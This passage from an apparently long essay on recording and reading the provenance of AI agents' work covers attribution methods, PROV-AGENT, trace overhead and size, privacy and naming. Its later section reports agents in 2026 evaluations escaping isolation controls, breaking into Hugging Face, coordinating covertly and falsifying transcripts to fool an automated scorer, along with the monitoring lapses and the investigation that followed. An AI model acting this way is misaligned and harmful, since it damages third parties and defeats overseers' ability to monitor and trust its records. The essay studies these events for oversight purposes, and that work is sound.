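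### The lineage of a ten-call run

Suppose a neuroscientist asks an agent why the atlas brain looks blurred. The agent makes ten model calls in sequence, and each prompt contains the request and everything that happened in the earlier calls:

| Call | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | lists the files in the folder |
| 2 | reads the lab notes, which mention that the third volunteer moved during the scan |
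| 3 to 6 | opens the headers of the four scans, one per call |
| 7 | runs a quality check, which gives Anatomy Image 3 the worst score |
| 8 | checks the free disk space |
| 9 | looks up the version of the imaging software |
| 10 | recommends leaving out Anatomy Image 3 |

If the recorder links every call to everything it read, call 2 gets one link to an earlier call, call 3 gets two, and call 10 gets nine, for a total of 45. A query for what led to the recommendation returns all nine earlier calls, including the disk check. The lineage of any call is just all the calls before it, which the neuroscientist could see from the numbering. The brain-atlas query, by contrast, left out 4 of 15 steps, and those four were irrelevant to the picture.

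Following the links forwards doesn't help either. If the lab notes turn out to belong to another study, the graph marks all eight later calls as suspect. Bowers and colleagues found the same problem in Kepler, where an actor that never signalled a reset appeared to depend on everything it had read. An agent starting a new conversation with an empty history is something like a reset, but no event within a conversation marks when a text stops affecting later calls.

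Ordinary provenance still works for the files that tools read and write. If the agent ran align_warp and softmean itself, a recorder tracing those programs could show which scans went into the atlas, but not why the agent chose a particular setting or recommended dropping a scan.

Some security researchers deliberately treat a response as depending on everything the model read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method that marks each response with the labels of all the messages the model read, and acknowledges that this may be "overly conservative". The runtime in *Agent libOS* (2026) never drops a label merely because the model seems not to have used a text. This caution makes sense when one missed link could leak a confidential file, but it does little to help a neuroscientist decide what to check first.

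### What would show that a text mattered?

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ignore part of their input. It ran prompts from open-source programs on four small open models. Each prompt was a template with slots for values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Three larger language models voted on whether each slot affected the output, and they judged that between 12% and 14% of the slots had no visible effect. The study tested only single calls, and the unused share is probably higher in an agent's long history, where old tool results pile up.

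Researchers have three main kinds of evidence for separating the texts a model used from those it merely read, and each has a known weakness:

| Evidence | Method | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| removal | delete one text and see whether the output becomes less likely | another text contains the same information |
| sensitivity | calculate how much small changes to a text would shift the output | the model is almost certain of its answer |
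| attention | measure how much weight the model gave each text while writing | the model read a text without using it |

In the ten-call run, the lab notes and the quality check both point to Anatomy Image 3. Removing only one of them would probably not change the agent's recommendation, so a removal test could wrongly suggest that neither affected it. Xu and colleagues tested this weakness by adding two extra copies of a value to a prompt. Removal ranked the text that the model had used above unrelated text at least 93% of the time without the copies, but only 54% to 69% of the time with them, compared with 50% for guessing.

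Their own tool, Sightline, learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. When they set it to miss about 1% of the true links, it discarded 44% to 66% of the false ones and took no more than 0.2 seconds per call. It did less well on agents. In 120 tool-calling turns by an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it discarded half of the false links but missed 3.9% of the true ones.

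Errors also accumulate as lineage is traced back through several calls. A false link from call 10 to call 8 brings in whatever call 8 used, while a missed link cuts off everything behind it. If a chain had nine links and the tool had an independent 3.9% chance of missing each one, it would recover the whole chain only about 70% of the time.

Companies that sell access to closed models do not expose the models' attention. Xu and colleagues got around this by having one open model read the recorded calls of another, with little loss of accuracy on average. The alternative is to ask a large model to judge each link. Each judgement took about 13 seconds and cost them about $0.04, so having one model judge the 45 links of the ten-call run would cost less than $2. A run of 100 calls has 4,950 links, which would cost about $200 to judge, or more if the longer history made each judgement more expensive.

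Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, used the order of events. They showed a finished run to the model one piece at a time and calculated, after each piece, how likely the model was to take the action *a* that the agent eventually took. The score of piece *i* is the increase it brings:

*g*ᵢ = log *p*(*a* | pieces 1 to *i*) − log *p*(*a* | pieces 1 to *i* − 1)

In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, a financial assistant with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. Their method gave the highest score to an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. A scientist would want this kind of answer. But in the atlas example, the lab notes might get most of the credit just because the agent read them before it ran the quality check. Qian and colleagues tested only eight runs, and they checked the results against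 sentences that five people had marked as decisive. Those marks reflect people's judgment of which sentence should have mattered, so they can't confirm which one actually influenced the agent.

Rerunning the agent gives more direct evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that makes the agent choose one step again and continue from there, repeats this many times, and compares the outcomes. Choosing call 2 again also changes all the later choices, so an irrelevant early step can look important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a fresh choice still clearly changes the outcome. Testing every step of the ten-call run with 20 repeats each would take about 1,100 model calls if the reruns were as long as the original. Shah validated the method on artificial cases with known answers and left out tools with real side effects, such as one that issues a refund. *Beyond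 Skill Evolution* (2026) proposes a test that needs less computation, keeping the earlier steps fixed and changing only what the model sees at one decision.

The method that takes the least computation is to read the agent's own explanation. *TRACE* (2026) does this with a single model call, using the agent's written reasoning as its main evidence. This works only to the extent that the reasoning accurately describes what influenced the agent.

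For all these methods, the recorder has to keep the exact text of each prompt as well as the list of calls. Reruns also require the model's version, its settings and the state of the tools.

### PROV-AGENT

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended W3C PROV to cover AI agents. The team, mostly from the US national laboratories Oak Ridge and Argonne, wanted to link the record of an agent's work to the record of the rest of a scientific workflow. Some agent software already logged prompts and responses, but usually separately from the data and programs around them.

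Souza and colleagues made the AI agent a special case of PROV's existing "agent" class and added classes for its work:

| Class | What it represents | Main links |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | the AI agent | tools, responses and decisions point to it as responsible |
| AgentTool | one execution of a tool | to its inputs and outputs, and to the model calls that informed it |
| AIModelInvocation | one call to a model | to the prompt and model it used and the response it produced |
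| AIModel | the model's name, provider and settings | from the calls that used it |
| Prompt and ResponseData | the text sent and the text received | to the model call |

The same graph holds the ordinary workflow steps, their data, where each step ran, and how much computing power it used.

To record an agent's work, a programmer adds one line above the code of each tool and wraps the language model in an object from Flowcept, a provenance recorder that the team extended. Flowcept then stores each tool's inputs and outputs, along with each prompt and response. It would not record a file that a tool opened without declaring it as an input, and Taverna would have had much the same gap.

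The demonstration concerned a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. For each layer of metal, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the results of several control options, and another program scores them. The agent then uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to choose one. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not finished, so the team demonstrated its queries on a workflow that imitated the real one.

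The five example queries retrieve the complete lineage of a decision, the options and reasoning for layer 2, the prompt and response behind a surprising choice, the later effects of a decision, and the source and spread of faulty data. The queries about a single layer look the most useful because they lead an engineer straight to the model's input text. The complete lineage is much less selective because each decision uses the previous one. With five step executions per layer, as in the paper's diagram, tracing layer 1,000 back to the start would return about 5,000 executions.

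The printer is also an easy case. The steps are the same for every layer, and the agent chooses between control options, not courses of action, so someone could have drawn the whole process in advance as a loop. The graph treats each prompt as a single item, so it can't show which part of a prompt mattered. A user who asks for the reasoning gets the explanation the model wrote.

Souza and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary. They showed that the graph could support the five queries, but did not report how much time or storage the recording took, how accurate the answers were, or whether engineers found them useful. The software stored only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the design allows for version details. According to *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), Flowcept limits its overhead by sending messages in batches in the background, as Kepler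 did.

### Capture time

Recording adds little time to an agent's work, as researchers found earlier for long workflow computations, because a model call often takes seconds and saving its text takes far less.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, timed two recorders on Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. Both work in the operating system, so the agent's own code stays the same. The recorder from *AgentSight* (2025) watches network traffic and system activity and later works out which actions belong to which model call. AgentLoupe, the team's own recorder, also attaches a label to the processes and files that the agent touches. The figures are averages of five runs:

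| Task | Without recording | Added by AgentSight | Added by AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| study a code repository | 167 seconds | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| write a small program | 100 seconds | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| compile a program | 23 seconds | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Differences of a few per cent are uncertain because network delays and the number of model calls vary from run to run. For example, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster with its labels switched off.

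Recording at the level of requests can add less overhead. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports that tracing added 0.1% to the time an agent took to answer a request. As with workflows, the overhead can be high for very small operations. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), a recorder that also checks each action added 65.9% overhead to a minimal single task but 4.4% to batches of tasks running together.

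### Trace size

PASS records took up much less storage than the data, but agent traces can take up many times more than the data because agents often save the same text repeatedly.

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, using the same model, tools and tasks. In each of ten tasks, the agent answered five questions about 600 KB of documents. SmolAgents, CrewAI and LangGraph all answered every question correctly, but SmolAgents kept nothing, CrewAI kept 0.32 MB per task and LangGraph kept 5.10 MB.

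In a second test, an agent read a 2 KB status file 200 times, and LangGraph ended up storing 323 MB. Storing each reading once would take 0.4 MB. But a framework that saves the whole history after every reading stores 1 + 2 + ... + 200 = 20,100 copies of the file, or about 40 MB. The rest of the 323 MB is presumably other messages and the framework's own data.

Runs outside such tests can also leave a lot of data. In *M4Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with health records, 800 folders from runs of the Codex agent took up 48 GB, an average of 60 MB each, including the output files. Yu and colleagues measured a commercial system for preparing price quotes. One task left 131 MB of data for 2.6 MB of finished work, though the median task left only 0.7 MB.

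The workflow-era remedy of storing each repeated text only once also works well for agent records. When Yu and colleagues did this, the records shrank by a factor of 5 to 33, and every restored file passed their checks. Large traces are therefore mostly due to how frameworks save them.

A trace's size is also a poor guide to what it contains. Six of the eight frameworks recorded enough to rebuild the conversation the model had seen at each step, in traces ranging from 0.33 to 5.10 MB. Only two of the six also saved the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Three left it in the program's code, where a later edit could overwrite it, and one had no system prompt.

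In 2010, Groth and colleagues proposed keeping the workflow and recomputing the rest. This does not work for an agent, because it has no fixed workflow to rerun. Shah also notes that models on a provider's servers can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, although a local model with a fixed random seed repeated its answers exactly. For most agents, a prompt or response that nobody saved cannot be recovered.

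The findings on human work partly apply to agents. Many frameworks save a trace without extra effort, and PROV-AGENT requires only about a line of code per tool. But someone still has to add it to every tool and label the results that matter to a scientist.

### Privacy

AgentLoupe captures messages before encryption and after decryption, so its records contain plain-text prompts, which may include whole documents. If an agent opened a patient's file in call 3 of a ten-call run, the file would appear in the prompts of the seven later calls, and a trace that saved every prompt would hold seven copies.

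Storing repeated text only once avoids duplicates but complicates deletion. Yu and colleagues point out that deleting a reference to a text is not enough, because the text itself remains, and that the software must check whether any other trace still uses the text before erasing it. The codes that identify repeated texts can also reveal that two customers hold the same document.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, lists privacy exposure as a drawback of more detailed records, along with storage and labelling. Nobody appears to have measured this exposure, for example by counting how many traces contain personal data or how many people can open them.

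### Names when agents pass work to each other

Suppose an agent from one company cleans a table of brain measurements and saves it as "clean_v2.csv". It sends the file to an agent from another company, with a message that it removed two outliers and that the average thickness is now 2.6 mm. The second agent saves the file as "attachment-1.csv" and writes a report that includes the average.

Agents' records have the same main naming problem as the 2007 Challenge, so tracing the report's lineage stops at "attachment-1.csv". Checksums can still match the file across the two records, as long as both recorders stored one and the second agent's software did not alter the file.

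Checksums can't connect the average in the report to the first agent, because the second agent read it in a message and reworded it. The two recorders could give the message a shared identifier, following the 2007 proposal that whoever creates an item should name it. That would show that the message arrived, but not that the report relied on it, since the second agent might have calculated the average from the file instead.

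Testing this by deleting the message is difficult when several agents work together. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that removing one agent's message also changes the input of every agent that reads it, which biases the comparison. The scientist would also need the second company's prompts, which the company may not want to share.

AgentLoupe solves part of the naming problem on a single computer. It ties its label to the operating system's internal number for a file rather than to the file's name. When a later session opens the file, AgentLoupe can link the file to the model call that wrote it. A new request from the user gets a new label that points back to the old one, which keeps separate tasks from merging into one long history. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how many links are false or missing. The label also stays in that computer's operating system, so it would not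 travel with a file that one company sends to another.

File versions caused problems between PASS and PLUS, and they matter at least as much for agents, which may rewrite the same file many times in an hour. Agent libOS gives versioned items permanent references, but another company's agent would have to record the same references to preserve the link.

A shared format leaves the same gaps as before. Two companies could adopt PROV-AGENT's classes and still record in different detail, with one storing every prompt and the other only the final result of each task, as CrewAI did. If the second company's agent ran on SmolAgents with its default settings, the chain of records would end there, even though no one had refused to take part. PROV-AGENT did not test such an exchange, because Flowcept gathered all the records into one database.

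Teams translated each other's records easily in 2007, but they all knew the brain-atlas workflow. Translating records between two agents may be harder because the agents chose their own steps, so the person writing the translation has no diagram to check an unfamiliar record against. There is no known exercise like the Provenance Challenges in which developers tried to join the records of agents from different makers.

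## Will the recorded lineage of AI agents be read?

Many agent frameworks save traces automatically, so missing records are less of an obstacle for agents than they were for workflow provenance. But people could still leave the traces unread, as Taverna's users did with the records of their runs.

### Why the gap could return

Developers usually turn on tracing to fix their own software, but other people may need the trace for different reasons. If an agent tells a neuroscientist to leave out Anatomy Image 3, a reviewer may want to check that advice a year later. The reviewer had no say in what the developer saved and may not be allowed to see it. In the MITRE case, too, the burden and the benefits fell on different people. Chapman and Rosenthal also admitted that research on using provenance for security, including their own, had not identified a large group of users who would want to invest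 in it.

Agent traces are also long and numerous. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and a person needs ten minutes to read each trace. Reading them all would take about 208 people working eight hours a day.

Audit rules may not help much. A company can comply with a logging rule by storing its logs, even if nobody could use them to answer a question. Chapman and Rosenthal compared people asked to supply metadata without any motivation to do so with the many who leave the document properties in Microsoft Word blank. Software fills in most of an agent's trace, but someone still has to write down which decision a run supported, and a mandate alone probably wouldn't get them to do it carefully.

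### Why agents could be different

The best-documented uses of workflow provenance involved people improving or repairing their own work, and agent developers have at least as much reason to use recorded lineage this way. An agent run has no workflow diagram, so the trace may be the only way to find out what the agent did.

Developers may well open traces every day and still leave most of them unread. If the company's developers opened 50 of each day's 10,000 runs, 99.5% would go unread. Those 50 could be enough for debugging, but they would do little to help a reviewer with a question about one of the other runs.

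Language models could also spare people from learning a query language. A model can turn a question in everyday language into a query, or read the trace and answer directly.

### Turning a plain question into a query

*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, by several of the researchers who designed PROV-AGENT, describes a program that lets scientists question the record of a workflow while it runs:

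1. The program keeps a summary of each kind of step, with the names and types of its inputs and outputs and a few example values.
2. When a user asks a question, the program sends it to a language model along with this summary, some worked examples and a set of guidelines, such as which field contains the start time.
3. The model writes a short piece of code to search a table of recent records.
4. The program runs the code and shows the user the result as a table, chart or summary.

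The model receives the summary instead of the full records, so answering a question takes about the same amount of computation whether the workflow has run once or a thousand times.

The team wrote 20 questions about a small artificial workflow of mathematical steps, with code to answer each one. GPT and Claude then acted as judges, comparing the code that five models generated with the team's own and scoring it from 0 to 1. These are the average scores that GPT's code received from the GPT judge:

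| What the model received with each question | Average score |
|---|---|
| its role, a description of the table and the required output format | 0.06 |
| the same, plus worked examples and the summary of steps | 0.56 |
| the same as in the first row, plus worked examples and guidelines | 0.92 |
| all of these, plus example values | 0.97 |

The top score probably overstates how well the program works, because the team had adjusted the guidelines by hand on the same artificial workflow until it was satisfied with the results. GPT was also judging its own code, although Claude still gave that code 0.91.

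A live demonstration is better evidence of how the program would handle unfamiliar work. A scientist asked ten questions about a chemistry workflow running on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to calculate the energy needed to break each bond in ethanol. The paper reports that the program answered over 80% correctly or partly correctly, but it lists only eight such answers out of ten. One wrong answer gave ethanol 81 atoms instead of nine because the program had also counted the atoms in all the fragments, an error a chemist would notice immediately. Another answer had the right number but the wrong unit, which made the energy look about four times too small and would be easier to miss.

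Most of the ten questions were about results, such as which bond was strongest, and none was about everything that had led to a result. The table of recent records could not easily represent queries that follow many links, so the team left those for future work. The demonstration therefore did not cover questions like the Challenge's query about Atlas X Graphic. The program also relied on programmers giving their variables meaningful names, much as Taverna users relied on well-named ports.

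A language model can do much of the work of writing a query. But the scientist was taking part in a demonstration, so we can't tell how often scientists would ask such questions in their own work. The team said it was also using the program in the metal-printing project but gave no figures.

### Finding the faulty step

A model could read the trace and point a developer to the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* using Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each log is labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

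The best of the three methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

These figures are from 2025 and probably understate what models can do now. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were not good enough for practical use, but developers have since released much stronger ones. An investigation in the summer of 2026 gives more recent evidence of how well models read traces, but it did not produce a comparable score.

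### Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders could learn from the records. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August.

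The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other on an improvised message board. From these records, they established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also worked out the order of the main events and how the agents had divided the work. They concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks.

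Much of this work was tracing lineage, including which agents had written and read particular messages. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had assignments that went back to a single coordinating agent, directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. Builders of workflow systems hoped people would ask this kind of question about origins, but the investigators answered it with text searches and language models instead of a provenance graph.

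The transcripts lacked some basic information that workflow systems had recorded 20 years earlier. In 2006, Taverna stored a start time for every step, but these transcripts had only approximate times for the start and end of each run. The investigators had to estimate when individual actions happened, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its working environment had been reset.

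Other entries were false. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had run one command while the transcript showed another. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and were looking for ways to fool it. METR found only small tests of the technique but could not rule out cases that were harder to spot. Designers of workflow recorders had to deal with missing information, but did not have to worry about a program like align_warp tampering with its own record.

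The volume of text was the greatest difficulty. Many transcripts contained several million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Even if each transcript had only one million, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from the company. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to write summaries from the point of view of the agents they were describing, and some summaries may have made bad behaviour look more innocent than it was. METR could not rule out deliberate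 deception, because other agents based on the same model had taken part in the attack.

Even so, METR considered the investigation completely infeasible in the available time without AI. But relying on models to read the records left the investigators less confident in their conclusions than they would have been after a simpler incident that people could study by hand.

### When people looked

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs well before the investigators arrived. The dates below come from METR, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

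| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| late May | an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some agents using the internet without permission | the people who later led the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board | staff on call let the evaluation continue |
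| 5 July | an outage led to a security investigation | the security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, which erased the board |
| 19–20 July | another alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI uncovered the agents' activity and connected it to the attack of 11–13 July |
| 29 July–16 August | outside investigators read transcripts and messages | they published their findings on 26 August |

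People looked at some of the evidence in May and June, but they either missed its importance or did not pass it on to those who needed it. The rebuilding in July then destroyed messages that might have helped later. METR's investigators saw only one transcript from before the erasure.

OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning in other settings, but it was not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of such behaviour. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Software will then use the record without anyone choosing to look at it, as happens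 with Nextflow's cache.

In this investigation, as with workflow systems, people studied the records closely once they had an urgent problem. Unlike in the documented workflow cases, the readers were outsiders, but they had far more help than most outsiders could expect, including unredacted transcripts and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. A customer who merely doubted an agent's answer would probably get neither.

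### Choose the questions before choosing what to record

PASS recorded almost everything, which left users with answers as large as 5 MB. Designers of agent recorders should decide which questions people need to answer and make sure the record can answer them. Souza and colleagues began PROV-AGENT this way, by listing four kinds of query it should support.

METR and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions for the Hugging Face investigation, including one about the order of the agents' main actions, but by then the transcripts had been recorded. If someone had planned for that question before the evaluations began, the transcripts would probably have included a time for each action.

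But people often can't predict which questions will matter. Few designers of a cybersecurity test would have thought to ask which agents were exchanging messages through a service for installing software. METR could investigate this because OpenAI had kept long transcripts, even though nobody had designed them to answer that question. The agents might have acted differently in a rerun.

For agents, it is therefore safer to keep the full text and add details such as times, identifiers and scientific labels, based on the expected questions. However, keeping the full text increases the risk to privacy.

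### Give the people who record something in return

In the MITRE case, only the two participants who got something useful in return adopted provenance. Chapman and Rosenthal thought software vendors might build in recording if it helped them sell their products. For agents, the benefit could be a tool that shows developers where two recorded runs of the same task began to differ.

Chapman and Rosenthal also cited research suggesting that people need motivation, ability and a reminder before they act. An alert that opens the relevant part of a trace would remind a developer to look and make looking easier.

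However, companies may be unwilling to keep a record that could be used against them, even if it helps with debugging. About two days before OpenAI published its findings, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident, and Axios reports that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. METR's investigators knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

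Companies may therefore have enough incentive to keep good records for debugging, but they will probably keep the records audits need only if they are also required to. A company can satisfy a simple logging rule without keeping anything useful, so auditors should test whether an outsider can answer specific questions from the records.

### Name data where it is created

Because of the naming problems in 2007, some participants proposed that the software that creates a data item should also name it. The software that runs agents could likewise give every run, file and message an identifier and pass it along with the item.

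METR's investigators had to work with names the agents had chosen for themselves. They first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it usually referred to a particular agent. To estimate how much of the agents' activity on the board their transcripts covered, they took 100 random messages and searched for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90%. If each message had carried a reliable identifier for the run that wrote it, they could have checked every message automatically.

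Such identifiers work only in channels that the designers know about. The agents wrote their messages as directory names in a service for installing software, so a recorder designed for ordinary messages between agents would have missed them. Agents can also drop an identifier when they reword a message, or attach a false one.

It would help if shared services recorded which run created each entry, whatever the entry was for, and kept the record where agents couldn't change it. But the agents obtained administrator access to this service, so they might have been able to change a log kept inside it. They also exchanged some files through outside services, where OpenAI could not have assigned the names.

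### Measure how often people read the records

Without published query logs, we can't tell how often people used workflow provenance. Agent developers could easily avoid this gap, because the software that displays a trace can count how often people open it. Developers could also use that software to ask people what they wanted to know and whether they found it.

A simple count could be very misleading, though. Monitoring software can open every trace, and METR's analysis agents went through more than a thousand in a few days, so a useful count would have to separate people from programs. People may not act on what they read, either. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June would have added to the count, but the evaluation continued. If managers rewarded a high count, employees could raise it by opening traces they didn't need.

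A low count isn't always a sign of failure either. Investigators rarely need an aircraft's flight recorder, but it is very valuable after a crash. A more informative study would follow a sample of real questions and measure how many of them people could answer from the records, how long it took, and whether the answers changed what people did. Companies could also run drills before anything goes wrong, by giving someone outside the team an old trace and asking them to explain one of the agent's decisions.
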